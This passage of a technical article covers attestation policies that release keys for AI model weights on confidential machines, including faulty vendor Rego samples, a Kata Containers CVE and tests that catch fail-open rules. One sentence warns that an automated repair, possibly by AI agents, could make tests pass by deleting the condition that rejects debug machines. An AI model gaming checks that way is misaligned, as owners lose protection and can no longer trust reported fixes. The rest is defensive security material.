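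The third line requires Intel TDX. Google Cloud's *Attestation assertions* gives the value as `INTEL_TDX`, but its *Attestation token claims* gives `GCP_INTEL_TDX`. An owner who copies the wrong one locks out every machine, which is easy to notice. The two pages also disagree about the `dbgstat` claim for debug images, which is "enable" on one page and "enabled" on the other. A mistake here could do harm, because the condition `assertion.dbgstat != "enable"` would accept a debug image that reports "enabled". Both pages agree that production images report "disabled-since-boot", so the owner should require that value.

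**The container.** The image's digest identifies the owner's software. Google's tutorial also tests the image's address, but an address ending in `:latest` can later point to different software. Instead of a digest, the owner can require a signature from a particular key, as with PCR8 on AWS, so the condition doesn't have to change with each release. The digest doesn't cover a command line or environment variables that the operator sets at launch. If the image permits such changes, the owner can require the claims `cmd_override` and `env_override` to be empty. Google's sample token has neither claim, and reading a missing claim in CEL is an error, so the owner should first test the condition on a machine that ought to pass.

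**The operator.** The fifth line requires the machine to run under the hosting company's agreed account.

The last line requires the GPU to be in NVIDIA's confidential mode. A machine without a GPU lacks this claim and fails. Google also shows a looser test, `has(assertion.submods.nvidia_gpu.gpus)`, which checks only that GPU claims exist, so a GPU in "DEVTOOLS" mode, which turns off the security protections, could pass. Google adds that `cc_mode` attests only to the GPU's driver, not the entire device. Confidential Space supports just one H100, so a model that needs eight GPUs can't run there.

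In the tutorial's final exercise, the hosting company substitutes its own container. The pool refuses the token with the message "The given credential is rejected by the attribute condition".

As on AWS, the condition restricts only one route to the key. An administrator whom the key's access policy allows to decrypt doesn't need the identity pool. If the policy gives access to everyone in the pool, and the pool has a second token issuer with a weaker condition, anyone who meets that weaker condition can also decrypt.

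### Where trust lies in the two designs

| | AWS KMS | Google Confidential Space |
|---|---|---|
| Who signs the evidence | AWS's hypervisor | the virtual TPM, which Google provides |
| Who checks it | KMS | Google Cloud Attestation |
| Where the owner's rule is | the key policy | the identity pool, together with the key's access policy |
| What the machine gets | a data key encrypted to its attested public key | an access token with which it can use the decryption key |

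The last row affects what a thief can do. On AWS, someone who steals the machine's credentials and copies its attestation document gets only a response they can't decrypt. Google's access token isn't tied to a key inside the TEE, so anyone who obtains it can use it until it expires. Google relies on encrypted connections, short token lifetimes and the approved container to protect the token.

The cloud provider takes part in the access decision in both designs. AWS produces the evidence, evaluates it and holds the key. Trail of Bits notes that KMS probably decrypts incoming connections outside its HSMs, so AWS insiders could in theory interfere with the exchange. Google Cloud's *Confidential Space security overview* treats the hypervisor, the virtual TPM and the attestation service as trusted, and excludes attacks on Google Cloud itself. Both systems can protect the weights from a separate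 company that rents and operates the machine, but they offer less protection to an owner who distrusts AWS or Google.

Google offers such an owner a partial alternative. A Confidential Space machine with Intel TDX can get its token from Intel Trust Authority instead, which Google Cloud recommends to customers who want the verifier and the infrastructure provider to be separate companies. But if the key stays in Google's key service, Google still evaluates the condition and performs the decryption. The owner can avoid this by keeping the key on a server elsewhere that checks the token itself. Google Cloud then advises putting a value derived from the encrypted connection into the token as a nonce, so that nobody can intercept the request and pose as the approved machine.

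## Which acceptance rules can these languages express, and which can they not?

Suppose the owner of the weights has five requirements:

1. The machine's measurement is on an approved list, and debug mode is off.
2. At least eight GPUs are present, and every one of them passes.
3. The security version is at least *n*, but slightly older machines may continue until a fixed date.
4. The CPU's evidence and the GPUs' evidence come from the same machine.
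5. Two owners must each approve.

A system may be unable to apply a rule because its language cannot express it or because its verifier does not supply the claim the rule tests. The table covers the systems from the earlier sections and NVIDIA's attestation SDK, which checks evidence from NVIDIA devices and applies a Rego policy to the results.

| System | 1. Image, debug mode | 2. Eight GPUs | 3. Version and end date | 4. Same machine | 5. Two owners |
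|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel Trust Authority | yes | yes | yes | no claim to test | two policies, one account |
| NVIDIA's SDK | no CPU claims | yes | versions are text | no CPU claims | one policy |
| Veraison | yes, on supported hardware | no GPU scheme | yes | no GPU scheme | one policy |
| Trustee | yes | yes in Rego, but one GPU per pod in Red Hat's product | yes | yes, through a hash in the CPU's report | one policy |
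| Azure Attestation | firmware only | no GPU claims | version only | no GPU claims | one policy |
| Azure Key Vault | firmware only | no GPU claims | no date, version uncertain | no GPU claims | one policy |
| AWS KMS | yes | no GPU claims | date only | no GPU claims | one policy |
| Google Cloud | yes | one GPU at most | on Google's schedule | left to Google's verifier | one policy |

Every language can express the first requirement. "Firmware only" refers to Azure's ordinary confidential virtual machines, whose launch measurement doesn't identify the operating system. "One policy" means both owners' conditions fit into a single policy, but whoever administers that policy can delete either owner's conditions.

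### Eight GPUs, all passing

The SDK gives its Rego policy a list with one entry for each GPU or NVSwitch (a chip that connects GPUs). According to NVIDIA's *Configuring attestation*, the policy must define a rule called `nv_match`, and attestation fails unless that rule is true.

NVIDIA's sample policy requires every entry to be a GPU and to satisfy the line `result.measres`. NVIDIA describes this as a check that all measurements match. But `measres` contains text, and Rego accepts any text as true, so "comparison-fail" satisfies the line as well as "success" does. The sample also sets no minimum number of devices. This version corrects both faults:

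```rego
package policy
import future.keywords

default nv_match := false

gpus := [d | some d in input; d["x-nvidia-device-type"] == "gpu"]

nv_match if {
    count(gpus) >= 8
    every d in input {
        d.measres == "success"
        d.secboot == true
    }
}
```

| Devices in the list | NVIDIA's sample | Version above |
|---|---|---|
| Eight good GPUs | pass | pass |
| Eight good GPUs and some good switches | **fail** | pass |
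| Eight GPUs, one with "comparison-fail" | **pass** | fail |
| One good GPU | **pass** | fail |
| None | **pass** | fail |

For the third and fifth rows, I assume that the SDK passes such a list to the policy and doesn't stop earlier. A later sample, in NVIDIA's *Introduction* to its command-line tool, also tests secure boot and debug status.

On AWS and Azure, the guest has to check the GPUs itself and can use the SDK with this policy to do so. The policy file then has to be part of the measured image, or the host could replace it. NVIDIA's *Command Reference* shows that the tool can also read GPU evidence from a file, so the owner's key server could run the check itself.

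Intel Trust Authority accepts at most eight GPUs per request, so a machine with sixteen needs two requests and no single policy sees all its GPUs. Counting entries also doesn't prove that there are eight different devices. Intel's token includes an identifier for each GPU, `ueid`, and a policy can count the distinct ones:

```rego
count({d.ueid | d := input.nvgpu.claim_details[_]}) == 8
```

The lack of counting and arrays in Azure Key Vault's grammar wouldn't by itself rule out the requirement. If a token named its GPUs the way Intel's does, eight `equals` conditions could test GPU-0 to GPU-7 by name, and a ninth could test NVIDIA's overall result in case there were more than eight GPUs. The obstacle is that no verifier Key Vault accepts issues a suitable token.

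### A minimum version and a deadline

In Intel's version of Rego, the third requirement takes two rules:

```rego
version_ok if input.tdx.tdx_seamsvn >= 263
version_ok if {
    input.tdx.tdx_seamsvn >= 262
    time.now_ns() < time.parse_rfc3339_ns("2027-03-01T00:00:00Z")
}
```

A machine whose TDX module has version 263 passes indefinitely, and one with version 262 passes until 1 March 2027. GPU driver versions are harder to compare because they are text, such as "590.48.01". Rego compares text character by character and would rank a future "1000.10" below "590.48", so a list of accepted versions is safer.

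Azure Attestation can compare integers, but none of Microsoft's samples reads a clock, so somebody has to replace the policy on the day the grace period ends. AWS has the opposite limitation. Its policies can test the date, but its attestation conditions contain only hashes, not version numbers. The owner can therefore set a deadline for an old image, with a separate allow statement that has this condition:

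```json
"Condition": {
  "StringEqualsIgnoreCase": {
    "kms:RecipientAttestation:NitroTPMPCR4": "ab12f0"
  },
  "DateLessThan": {"aws:CurrentTime": "2027-03-01T00:00:00Z"}
}
```

Here too, the policy needs a condition on PCR12, the command-line register. On Google Cloud, the `STABLE` attribute works like a grace period for the operating system image, but Google decides when it ends.

A ready-made grace period can differ from the one the owner intends. Intel's *Policy builder tool* (2024) describes a program that turns a short JSON file into Rego. Its keyword `ttl_period` sets a limit in months, counted from the date of the machine's patch level. The generated Rego applies this limit to every machine, including fully patched ones. With a limit of eight months, the policy refuses an up-to-date machine in the ninth month if Intel hasn't published a newer patch level by then.

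### Do the CPU and the GPUs belong together?

Valid CPU and GPU attestation results can come from different machines. For a performance comparison, Li, Ma and Yan (2026), in *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX*, attested a TDX machine in Singapore and an NVIDIA GPU in Beijing. A policy that required only a valid result from each would accept this pair as one machine.

Intel's client collects the CPU's and the GPU's evidence separately, and the GPU may be in a remote server. Intel lets policies compare claims from different devices, but its sample token contains no value that ties the CPU to the GPUs. The GPUs share a nonce, but the CPU's entry shows a different one, and Intel advises against using the GPU nonce in policies. The owner therefore has to trust the approved guest to send evidence only from its own GPUs, and trust that nobody else can assemble the request.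 Trustee's client ties the GPU evidence to the CPU by putting a hash of that evidence into the CPU's signed report.

Engineers from Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA have proposed a claim for this purpose. Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues (2026), in *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)*, define `ear_all_submods_bound`, with which the verifier states whether all components are provably bound to each other. The owner's rule would then be a single comparison:

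```rego
input.ear_all_submods_bound == "true"
```

The quotation marks are necessary because the claim's values are the strings "true", "false" and "unknown". A rule that named the claim without specifying a value would accept all three. The claim is optional, so the rule rejects tokens from verifiers that omit it.

The profile is an individual draft for machines on Azure, and two details limit its use for the weights. It assumes that GPUs don't share confidential data directly over links such as NVLink, but GPUs running a model spread over eight of them commonly do. It also puts the guest's public key in a claim called `ear_managed_keysets`, but Microsoft's Key Vault reads it from `x-ms-runtime.keys`. Key Vault could test the new claim with `equals`, but it couldn't encrypt the released key for the guest until one of the formats changed.

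In another draft, the IETF's *Composite Platform Attestation* (2026), one device, such as the platform's root of trust, signs a single token containing hashes of every other device's evidence. The verifier can then compare the set of devices with a description of the whole platform.

### Two owners

Suppose one company owns a base model and another has fine-tuned it, and both must approve each machine. With Intel Trust Authority, each company can write a policy, and the key server can require both policy IDs in the token. But both policies are in one customer account. Key Vault can combine both owners' conditions, but it joins verifiers with OR, so it can't require one token from each owner's verifier.

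In a more robust method, the owners encrypt the weights' key twice, first with one owner's key and then with the other's. Each owner keeps their key on their own server, so a machine can decrypt the weights only after both servers have approved it. This works with even the simplest policy language, because the encryption, rather than the policy, requires both approvals. The method fails if an image that one owner approves passes that owner's key on to another machine. Both servers also have to be available whenever a machine starts.

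Li and colleagues built a system for two parties who each want to keep a secret from the other and from the cloud operator. One owns a LoRA adapter, a small set of weights that adapts a public language model to a particular task, and the other is a client with confidential prompts.

Each party opens its own encrypted connection to the same TDX machine and sends a fresh challenge. The machine returns a quote containing a hash of the challenge, the connection's public key, the party's role, the boot log and several other values. The party then applies its own policy and releases its secret only if all four of these conditions hold:

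- The quote is cryptographically valid.
- The platform meets the party's policy.
- The software meets the party's policy.
- The hash matches this connection and this role.

The adapter's owner sends the decryption key first, and the client sends prompts once the model is ready. Because the hash includes the role, a quote made for the client doesn't work for the owner.

Both parties' checks succeeded in 144 sessions across 12 restarts. On another machine, an automatic update changed three entries in the boot menu. Intel's patch status was still "UpToDate", but the verifier rejected the boot log before the owner released the key. This is the intended behaviour, but it means both parties must update their policies whenever the guest changes. The two-party release also covered only the CPU. A model with 8 billion parameters took about 15 seconds to generate an answer on the CPU and 0.4 seconds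 on the GPU in Beijing.

### Separate conditions for each key

C8s, the system that Asad and colleagues designed for clusters of confidential machines, applies two decisions to a single key. A broker inside a TEE first checks three conditions:

1. The launch measurement is on the approved list, and the firmware is recent enough.
2. The container's hash is on a signed list.
3. The policy for this particular key allows its release to this combination of measurement and container.

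The third condition lets two model owners share hardware. Both owners' containers may be approved for the cluster, but neither container can get the other owner's key.

In the default mode, the broker then forwards the request to a "deposit service" that the key's owner runs. This service verifies the evidence again and can reject the request. Otherwise, it encrypts the key to the machine's attested public key, so the broker handles only ciphertext. Many cloud key managers can't encrypt a key to an outside public key, so C8s has a fallback mode in which the plaintext key passes through the broker's protected memory. Someone who had compromised the broker could read the key there.

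### What a stateless rule leaves out

The release rules in the table are stateless. They use the current request, stored reference values and sometimes the clock, but keep no record of earlier decisions, so they can't enforce a licence that allows only two copies of the model. If a hosting company starts fifty machines from the approved image, all fifty present the right measurement and get the key. On Azure, the owner can restrict release to named machines, but the same machine can still request the key any number of times.

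A release rule also cannot control the guest after the key is released. Kostal and colleagues note that their result describes the machine only at the moment it collected the evidence, so the operator has to block any later change, such as adding a GPU. If an attacker exploits a flaw in the running guest, the launch measurement stays the same.

Nobody can take back a released key, so a stricter policy can only prevent later releases. The machine needs the key only until it has decrypted the weights, and deleting the key after that leaves the decrypted weights in memory. Re-encrypting the stored weights under a new key doesn't help against someone who has both the old key and the old encrypted files.

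### Remedies and their costs

**Short-lived credentials.** An expiry date works better on a machine's permission to communicate than on the key, because the model stays in memory after decryption. In C8s, each workload needs a certificate to communicate inside the cluster. Certificates last for hours, and the broker renews one only after checking new evidence against the current rules. If the owner has withdrawn an image, its workloads lose their connections when their certificates expire. Asad and colleagues use no other form of revocation.

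This takes up to one certificate lifetime to work, and the weights remain in the disconnected machine's memory. Shorter lifetimes reduce the delay but give operators less time to repair the broker if it goes down. Existing certificates keep working during an outage, but with a one-hour lifetime, workloads start to lose contact within an hour.

**Repeated attestation.** Asking for new evidence every hour catches machines that no longer meet the rules, for example after the owner raises the minimum firmware version. It is less useful against a compromised guest, because the launch measurement doesn't change. A thousand machines with eight GPUs each would also produce 8,000 GPU reports an hour, and Intel warns that NVIDIA's service may throttle customers who don't supply a service key. Asad and colleagues consider new evidence for every user request infeasible, because the hardware can sign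 only a limited number of reports.

A machine that fails has to restart with an approved configuration. In Li and colleagues' tests, the 8-billion-parameter model was ready 158 to 182 seconds after a reboot, and about 29 of those seconds came after the key arrived. Larger models would take longer to load.

In C8s's default mode, the owner's deposit service sees every key release, so it could keep a count and refuse the third. Counting would make this broker harder to run reliably. C8s can run several copies of it without coordination because the same request always gets the same answer. With a counter, two copies could each release the last permitted key unless they shared one record. If they did share one, no machine could get the key while that record was unavailable.

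The number of releases can also differ from the number of running copies. A machine that crashes and restarts uses up a second release, and a hostile host could exhaust the allowance by restarting machines on purpose. The broker could instead grant a lease that the guest has to renew every hour. If renewal fails, the guest deletes the weights. Only code in the guest can delete them, so the owner has to review that code, include it in the measured image and give it a clock that the host can't slow down.

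Another option is to publish attestation reports and machines' public keys on a blockchain, where anyone can check them, as Lee, António and Khan (2024) propose in *Privacy-Preserving Decentralized AI with Confidential Computing*. They acknowledge that this adds delay and makes keys more complicated to revoke and update.

### Small languages or rich ones?

Policies in a small language are easier to analyse. For example, when a Key Vault policy uses only `equals` and a single verifier, and is written as a list of alternatives, an edit can't admit any additional machine if every alternative in the new policy contains all the conditions of some alternative in the old one. A reviewer can check this by hand. In Rego, the reviewer also has to consider missing claims, negation, empty lists and the clock.

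When a policy language can't express a requirement, something outside the policy has to enforce it. On AWS and Azure, the guest's software checks the GPU. In Azure Attestation, someone has to keep track of when a grace period ends. If a verifier summarises its checks as "compliant", the details of those checks are in the verifier's own code. The release policy looks simple because the difficult parts are elsewhere, possibly in code that nobody has reviewed as part of the policy.

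The choice of language depends mostly on whether the owner can identify that other code. An AWS release policy names the image that contains the GPU check, so a small language is reasonable there. The release policy for an ordinary Azure confidential virtual machine can't do this, so the owner is better off with a richer policy on a verifier that receives all the evidence, such as Trustee.

Intel's policy builder tries to combine both approaches by generating Rego from simple JSON, but someone still has to check the generated Rego. In one of Intel's published examples, the JSON sets no condition on debug mode, but the Rego shown as its translation requires `tdx_is_debuggable == true`. That policy would accept only machines whose memory the host can read and would refuse every production machine.

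## What mistakes do policy authors make, and which checks catch them?

The Intel example that accepts only machines in debug mode has a serious fault, and so does at least one other published policy. Mistakes that fail open, accepting machines the policy should refuse, are harder to notice because the approved machine still works. A hurried fix can also make a policy grant requests it used to refuse.

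### Two Intel samples that match no good machine

In August 2026, Intel's page on version 2 policies still had a faulty sample for TDX machines. With some lines left out, it looks like this:

```rego
seamsvn := [2,3]
match if {
    "tdx.tdx_mrseam" == "123abc"
    seamsvn[tdx.tdx_seamsvn]
    "tdx.tdx_is_debuggable" == false
}
```

The sample has three faults, and an author who tests it would find them one at a time:

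1. **A missing comma.** A later block, which adds values to the token, has no comma between two entries, so OPA can't parse the file.
2. **Claim names in quotation marks.** `"tdx.tdx_mrseam"` is a piece of text, not a reference to the claim. The line compares it with other text and is false for every machine.
3. **An array instead of a set.** The version number therefore selects a position in the list instead of being compared with the approved versions.

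The table shows the result after each repair for a machine that meets all the other conditions.

| State of the sample | Versions 0 and 1 | Versions 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| As published | invalid policy | invalid policy |
| Comma added | refuse | refuse |
| Quotation marks removed too | **match** | refuse |
| Array changed to the set `{2, 3}` | refuse | match |

The published sample therefore fails closed. After the first two repairs, it wrongly accepts the two old versions and rejects the two approved ones.

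Intel's sample token has version 2, so a test with these values would show that something is still wrong. But an author might respond by adding another accepted version, making the array `[1, 2, 3]`. Position 2 now exists, so the test passes, but versions 0 and 1 also match.

Intel's sample for a single GPU contradicts itself. One line requires the claim `x-nvidia-gpu-measurements-match` to be false, and the next requires the list of mismatches to be empty. A good GPU fails the first line, and a GPU with a mismatch fails the second. There are several ways to remove the contradiction:

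| Version of the rule | GPU without mismatches | GPU with one mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| As published | refuse | refuse |
| Second line deleted | refuse | **match** |
| First line deleted | match | refuse |
| `false` changed to `true` in the first line | match | refuse |

The last two rows assume that a good GPU's token contains an empty list. If the list is missing, the count has no value and the rule refuses.

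Intel's sample token describes a GPU with one mismatch. If an author tests with this token and deletes the second line of the policy, the token matches, but the policy now accepts only GPUs with the wrong measurements. Intel's sample policy for a CPU and GPU together tests for `true` and is safer to copy.

Another sample on the page, for TDX machines on Azure, fails open because it checks the TDX module, the virtual firmware and PCR 0 but not the debug flag. The policy is valid and good machines match it. Intel says its samples are only illustrations and may not suit a particular use.

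### Claims that change their names

Trustee's default resource policy has to refuse fake evidence from the sample attester. A bug report to Confidential Containers shows two versions of the rule. In Trustee 0.10.1, the condition was `input["tee"] != "sample"`. A later version has this condition instead:

```rego
not input["submods"]["cpu"]["ear.veraison.annotated-evidence"]["sample"]
```

The later rule reads an EAR token. The CPU's entry in that token has since changed from `cpu` to `cpu0`. Confidential Containers' *Attestation with Trustee* explains that each device has its own entry, so a number is useful when a machine has several devices of the same type.

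The next table applies each rule to each token format. "Correct" means that the rule rejects fake evidence and grants requests from genuine TEEs, which is all this default is meant to do. The third row shows the second rule with the new name.

| Condition | Token with `tee` | Token with `cpu` | Token with `cpu0` |
|---|---|---|---|
| `tee` `!=` "sample" | correct | refuses everyone | refuses everyone |
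| `not` ... `cpu` ... `sample` | **grants everyone** | correct | **grants everyone** |
| `not` ... `cpu0` ... `sample` | **grants everyone** | **grants everyone** | correct |

The difference arises because a comparison with a missing claim fails in Rego, while `not` succeeds.

An owner who saved the second rule and then upgraded Trustee would see no change for the approved machine, but the broker's policy would no longer stop a client without a TEE. Confidential Containers' *AGENTS.md*, a guide for contributors and coding agents, also says that release builds of the attestation service should exclude the sample verifier. If the owner's build follows this rule, fake evidence fails before it reaches the resource policy.

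The owner can avoid the problem by requiring a good value, such as `input.submods.cpu0["ear.status"] == "affirming"`. If the name changes again, no machine will pass until someone updates the condition.

The format of the requested path has also changed. The example policy in the February 2025 Confidential Containers documentation splits the path at its slashes and tests position 0, which is the repository. In the February 2026 version, the path is already a list. If an owner runs the old policy on the newer broker, `split` receives a list instead of text, OPA returns no value, and the rule fails closed. The 2026 example mistakenly tests position 1, an error introduced during the update.

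The 2026 page also has a leftover `cpu` in its path to the init-data claims. With that path, a rule that compares one of those claims with an approved value fails closed, but a rule that uses `not` to exclude a bad value fails open.

Misspelled names in an attestation policy can fail open too. Confidential Containers' *Attestation Policy (Developing)* requires a valid policy to give a number for at least one of the eight AR4SI facets. If an author writes `executable` instead of `executables` throughout, the policy is still valid because it grades `hardware`, but the token contains no judgement about the software. Red Hat's sample token shows that facets at 0 don't prevent an affirming status, so a modified image on good hardware could be "affirming". The resource policy can guard against this by also requiring an affirming value for `executables`.

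### Two names for one result

The examples in Confidential Containers' documentation use `allow` for the final result in some places and `allowed` in others. Both default policies in the bug report use `allow`, which suggests that the key broker reads this name. `allowed` may come from an older token format. According to the attestation policy guide, the "simple" format evaluates only a claim with that name.

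If the broker does read `allow`, mixing the two names is more dangerous than using only the wrong one. Suppose the owner starts with `default allow = true` for testing and later pastes strict `allowed` rules below it. The file looks restrictive, but `allow` is still true for every request.

A service can prevent this confusion by documenting the name it reads. Kosli, whose product checks software releases against Rego policies, has a "policy contract" that lists `allow` as a required Boolean.

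The documentation's condition on the `executables` grade reads the wrong path. Correcting the path isn't enough, because the condition requires a grade of 2, while Red Hat's printed policy gives an approved image a grade of 3 and its newer sample token has a grade of 4. Either fault causes the policy to deny access.

The explanation beside the condition may show where the wrong number came from. It gives 2 the meaning that AR4SI assigns to 3.

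### Policies that the software never reads

A correct policy has no effect if the software reads a different file. The user who reported the Trustee bug had replaced the default resource policy with one that allows every request. After an upgrade, the installation ignored the user's policy and kept using the default.

That user got a stricter policy than intended. An owner who had replaced the default with a strict policy would have got a looser one, and any genuine TEE could then have received the key. Trustee's release notes for version 0.12.0, as reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, list a fix for deploying resource policies on Kubernetes.

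Red Hat's instructions contained a similar error. The Korean manual page puts the owner's attestation policy in `default.rego`. Red Hat's *[Docs] Fix attestation policy CM in Trustee guides*, a high-priority bug report, changes the name to `default_cpu.rego`. If the service ignores the old name, it uses the built-in attestation policy instead. This fails open if the built-in policy is less strict than the owner's.

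The agent policy also has no effect if the guest image lacks the policy feature. According to the Kata Containers guide to the agent policy, a default build doesn't include it, so the person building the guest's file system has to set `AGENT_POLICY=yes`. The owner should therefore confirm that a forbidden command fails inside a running guest.

### CVE-2026-41326: a file-copying rule that allowed too much

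A fault in Kata Containers affected released software, unlike the documentation errors. Kata Containers lets the host copy files into a guest, and the agent policy is supposed to limit where they can go. According to NIST (2026), the US standards agency that runs the National Vulnerability Database, an oversight let an untrusted host write anywhere in the guest's workload image. The host could replace programs there and use them to copy out data, even from a confidential virtual machine.

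The fault was in the `CopyFile` policy and perhaps in the code that handles the request. It affected Kata Containers from version 3.4.0 to 3.28.0, and version 3.29.0 fixes it. NIST also lists Confidential Containers as affected from version 0.9.0 up to, but not including, 0.20.0.

This fault fails open, and stricter checks of the launch evidence wouldn't have revealed it. Suppose a hosting company starts the owner's approved image with the approved init-data. The launch measurement and the init-data hash are both correct, so Trustee releases the decryption key for the weights. The host then replaces the inference program with one that writes the weights to an unencrypted disk, which doesn't change the launch measurement.

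To fix a vulnerability in the guest image, the owner has to install the fixed version, which has a new measurement, and remove the old measurement from the approved list. Otherwise, the host can keep starting the vulnerable image. NVIDIA's *Appendix D. Lifecycle and Change Control* recommends preserving "rollback values" when the guest image or agent policy changes. After a security fix, the owner should keep those values outside the active list.

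An upgrade may not be enough if the owner wrote the agent policy by hand. The workshop example from confidential-devhub contains the line `default CopyFileRequest := true`, which doesn't restrict copying, so any protection has to come from the code that handles the request. Changing the value to `false` is safer, but the owner should check that the pod still starts, because it may need files that the host delivers this way.

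### What 1,159 repaired policies show

These cases come from a few projects, so they say little about which mistakes are common. Zhang and colleagues collected a larger sample of Rego defects, called RegoBench, which they presented at a software engineering conference in October 2026. They looked for repairs that developers had made in public GitHub repositories and narrowed the sample in stages:

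| Stage | Remaining repairs |
|---|---|
| Possible repairs from 2,847 active repositories | 54,821 |
| Substantive changes to a single Rego file | 8,643 |
| After removing duplicates and unclear cases | 3,071 |
| Old version fails OPA's checks or tests, and new version passes both | 1,159 |

For the last stage they used two OPA commands. `opa check` analyses a policy without running it, and `opa test` runs test cases. They then sorted the defects by the first error that appeared:

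| Type | Typical problem | Defects | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| PARSE | invalid syntax | 348 | 30% |
| TYPE | wrong type or number of arguments | 209 | 18% |
| SEM | passes `opa check` but fails `opa test` | 196 | 17% |
| REF | undefined reference or wrong import | 162 | 14% |
| BIND | wrong assignment operator or scope | 93 | 8% |
| PATH | missing path or unexpected input structure | 81 | 7% |
| RULE | recursion, conflicting rules or defaults | 70 | 6% |

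The 196 defects in the SEM row matter most for release policies, because these policies are valid but give the wrong answer. The true number of such policies may be higher, because in 698 of the 1,159 cases, fixing the first error exposed an error of another type. For example, Intel's TDX sample would count as PARSE because of its missing comma, although its most dangerous fault is the array.

The PARSE row may overstate how often authors write invalid code. Zhang and colleagues tested every policy with OPA 1.10.1, although the repositories' commits date from 2020 to mid-2024. PARSE includes problems with the syntax introduced for OPA 1.0, so some of these policies may have worked in the version their authors used.

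The sample has several limits as evidence about attestation policies:

- **It comes from general repositories.** Zhang and colleagues describe uses such as checking Kubernetes configurations, and don't report how many policies, if any, handle attestation.
- **It includes only changes to one Rego file.** If a verifier renames a claim and an author updates both the policy and the sample tokens, the repair falls outside the sample.
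- **Somebody must have found the defect.** A release policy that fails open may never receive a repair.
- **The seven types don't record the direction of failure.** A PATH error can refuse every machine or grant every request.

The study also tested a repair system, RegoMender, in which several AI agents edit a policy, run OPA's commands and undo changes that don't help. Its repaired policies passed `opa check` in 82.9% of cases and also passed the tests in 77.9%. About 256 of the 1,159 defects therefore remained, including about 58 for which the repair was valid Rego but still behaved incorrectly. RegoMender also repaired 86.4% of 132 cases based on published vulnerabilities.

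The tests for a release policy need to include machines that should be refused the key. If the only test is that the approved machine gets the key, an automatic repair can pass by deleting the condition that rejects machines in debug mode. The owner should write the refusal tests before asking a person or an AI system to repair the policy.

### What static checks can find

The next table shows which checks would expose the main mistakes. "Good token" means a test that an approved machine gets the key, and "bad token" means a test that an unsuitable machine does not.

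| Mistake | Fails | `opa check` | Good token | Bad token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing comma | closed | yes | yes | no |
| Claim names in quotation marks | closed | partly | yes | no |
| Array used as a set, `[2, 3]` | both ways | no | yes | yes, with version 0 or 1 |
| GPU must match and not match | closed | no | yes | no |
| `!=` on a renamed claim | closed | only with a schema | yes, with a current token | no |
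| `not` on a renamed claim | **open** | only with a schema | no | yes, with a current token |
| `allowed` instead of `allow` | closed | no | yes, on the real broker | no |
| No debug condition | **open** | no | no | yes, with a debug machine |

When the names are quoted, OPA's type checker should reject the comparison with `false`, because text can never equal a boolean. It should accept `"tdx.tdx_mrseam" == "123abc"`, because both sides are text. Intel's samples also omit the `package` line that OPA requires, so an author has to add one before running either command.

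Regal, the OPA project's linter, looks for valid code that is probably wrong. Open Policy Agent's *rule-assigns-default* describes a check for rules that assign the same value as their default. That check would flag the resource policy in Red Hat's 1.11 manual, which sets `allow` to true by default and again for affirming guests. Another check, for conditions that contain only constants, should find Intel's quoted names. Regal can't detect that a policy lacks a debug condition its owner wanted.

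A schema describes the names and types that the input may contain. If the author supplies one, `opa check` can compare the policy's claim paths with it. If the schema permits only `cpu0` as the name for the CPU, the check would catch a rule that still reads `cpu`, whether the rule uses `not` or `!=`. But the schema has to match the tokens the service issues now. According to Trustee's contributor guide, the project doesn't yet provide machine-enforceable schemas for all its data formats. Its developers instead announce unavoidable breaking changes in commit messages, for inclusion in the release notes.

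Intel Trust Authority checks GPU policies against a schema. If a policy reads `input.nvgpu.claim_details`, the service treats it as a multi-GPU policy and uses the schema for that format. If a policy reads `input.nvgpu.secboot`, the service treats it as a single-GPU policy, and it can pass validation even if the owner's machines use the multi-GPU format. In that case, the policy rejects those machines.

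### Tests with missing and hostile claims

`opa test` runs rules whose names begin with `test_`. The keyword `with` replaces the real input with test data, as in an example on Open Policy Agent's cheat sheet. These tests cover the small policy for the weights from the introduction to Rego:

```rego
package weights_test
import data.weights

images := ["0cc279"]
good := {
    "tdx": {"tdx_mrtd": "0cc279", "tdx_is_debuggable": false},
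    "nvgpu": {"secboot": true}
}

test_good_machine if {
    weights.allow with input as good
        with data.approved_images as images
}

test_each_claim_missing if {
    every path in ["tdx/tdx_mrtd", "tdx/tdx_is_debuggable",
                   "nvgpu/secboot"] {
        bad := json.remove(good, [path])
        not weights.allow with input as bad
            with data.approved_images as images
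    }
}
```

The first test checks that the policy accepts the good machine. The second removes one claim at a time and checks that the policy refuses each time. If the author had written the debug condition as `not input.tdx.tdx_is_debuggable`, the first test would still pass, but the second would fail because the policy would grant the key to a machine without a debug claim.

Other changes to the good token expose other mistakes:

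| Change | Mistake it can expose |
|---|---|
| Replace the debug value with the text "true" | the rule accepts anything it doesn't recognise as bad |
| Use a version below the minimum | an array in place of a set |
| Empty the list of GPUs | `every` without a count |
| Make one GPU fail | a condition that only one GPU has to satisfy |
| Rename the CPU's entry | `not` on a claim that may disappear |
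| Put an approved value in data that the guest supplies | the rule trusts the guest's description of itself |

Intel's sample token is an example of the last row. Its `tdx` section contains the machine's debug status, but also `attester_runtime_data`, which has an entry showing secure boot as on. A guest can supply runtime data with its evidence, and including a hash of this data in the signed report doesn't make the data true. A rule that reads secure boot from there therefore depends on the software that wrote the data. The owner should test what happens when a modified guest writes `true`.

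Saved tokens go out of date. If Trustee starts issuing tokens with a `cpu0` entry instead of `cpu`, a test that uses an old token will keep passing, even if the same rule now grants every real request. After each upgrade, the owner should collect a new token from the approved machine, compare its structure with the saved one and build the test cases from the new token.

`opa test` runs policies on OPA, but Trustee evaluates them with Regorus, which can treat `not` differently. Regorus is available as a library for Rust and other languages, so an owner can run the same test cases on it. These tests still don't check which rule name the broker reads or whether it loaded the right file.

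For that, the owner needs to send requests to the running system. NVIDIA's change-control table calls for positive and negative attestation tests and a check of the audit events after any update to Trustee, the verifier or the key store. Arm's tutorial for its confidential computing technology includes a useful negative test in which the client obtains an attestation token, but its first request for a secret is designed to fail. Unlike a test in which attestation itself fails, this shows that having a token isn't enough to get the secret.

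For the weights, a basic set of live tests could use a throwaway secret with the same policy as the real key:

| Request | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Approved image, normal mode | release |
| Approved image, debug mode | refuse |
| Genuine TEE, modified image | refuse |
| Approved image, altered init-data | refuse |
| Approved machine, another model's secret | refuse |
| Approved CPU, GPU with its protection off | refuse |

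The first request has to succeed, because otherwise a broken network or an expired certificate could explain all the refusals. The owner should also check the logs to confirm that each refusal came from the intended condition.

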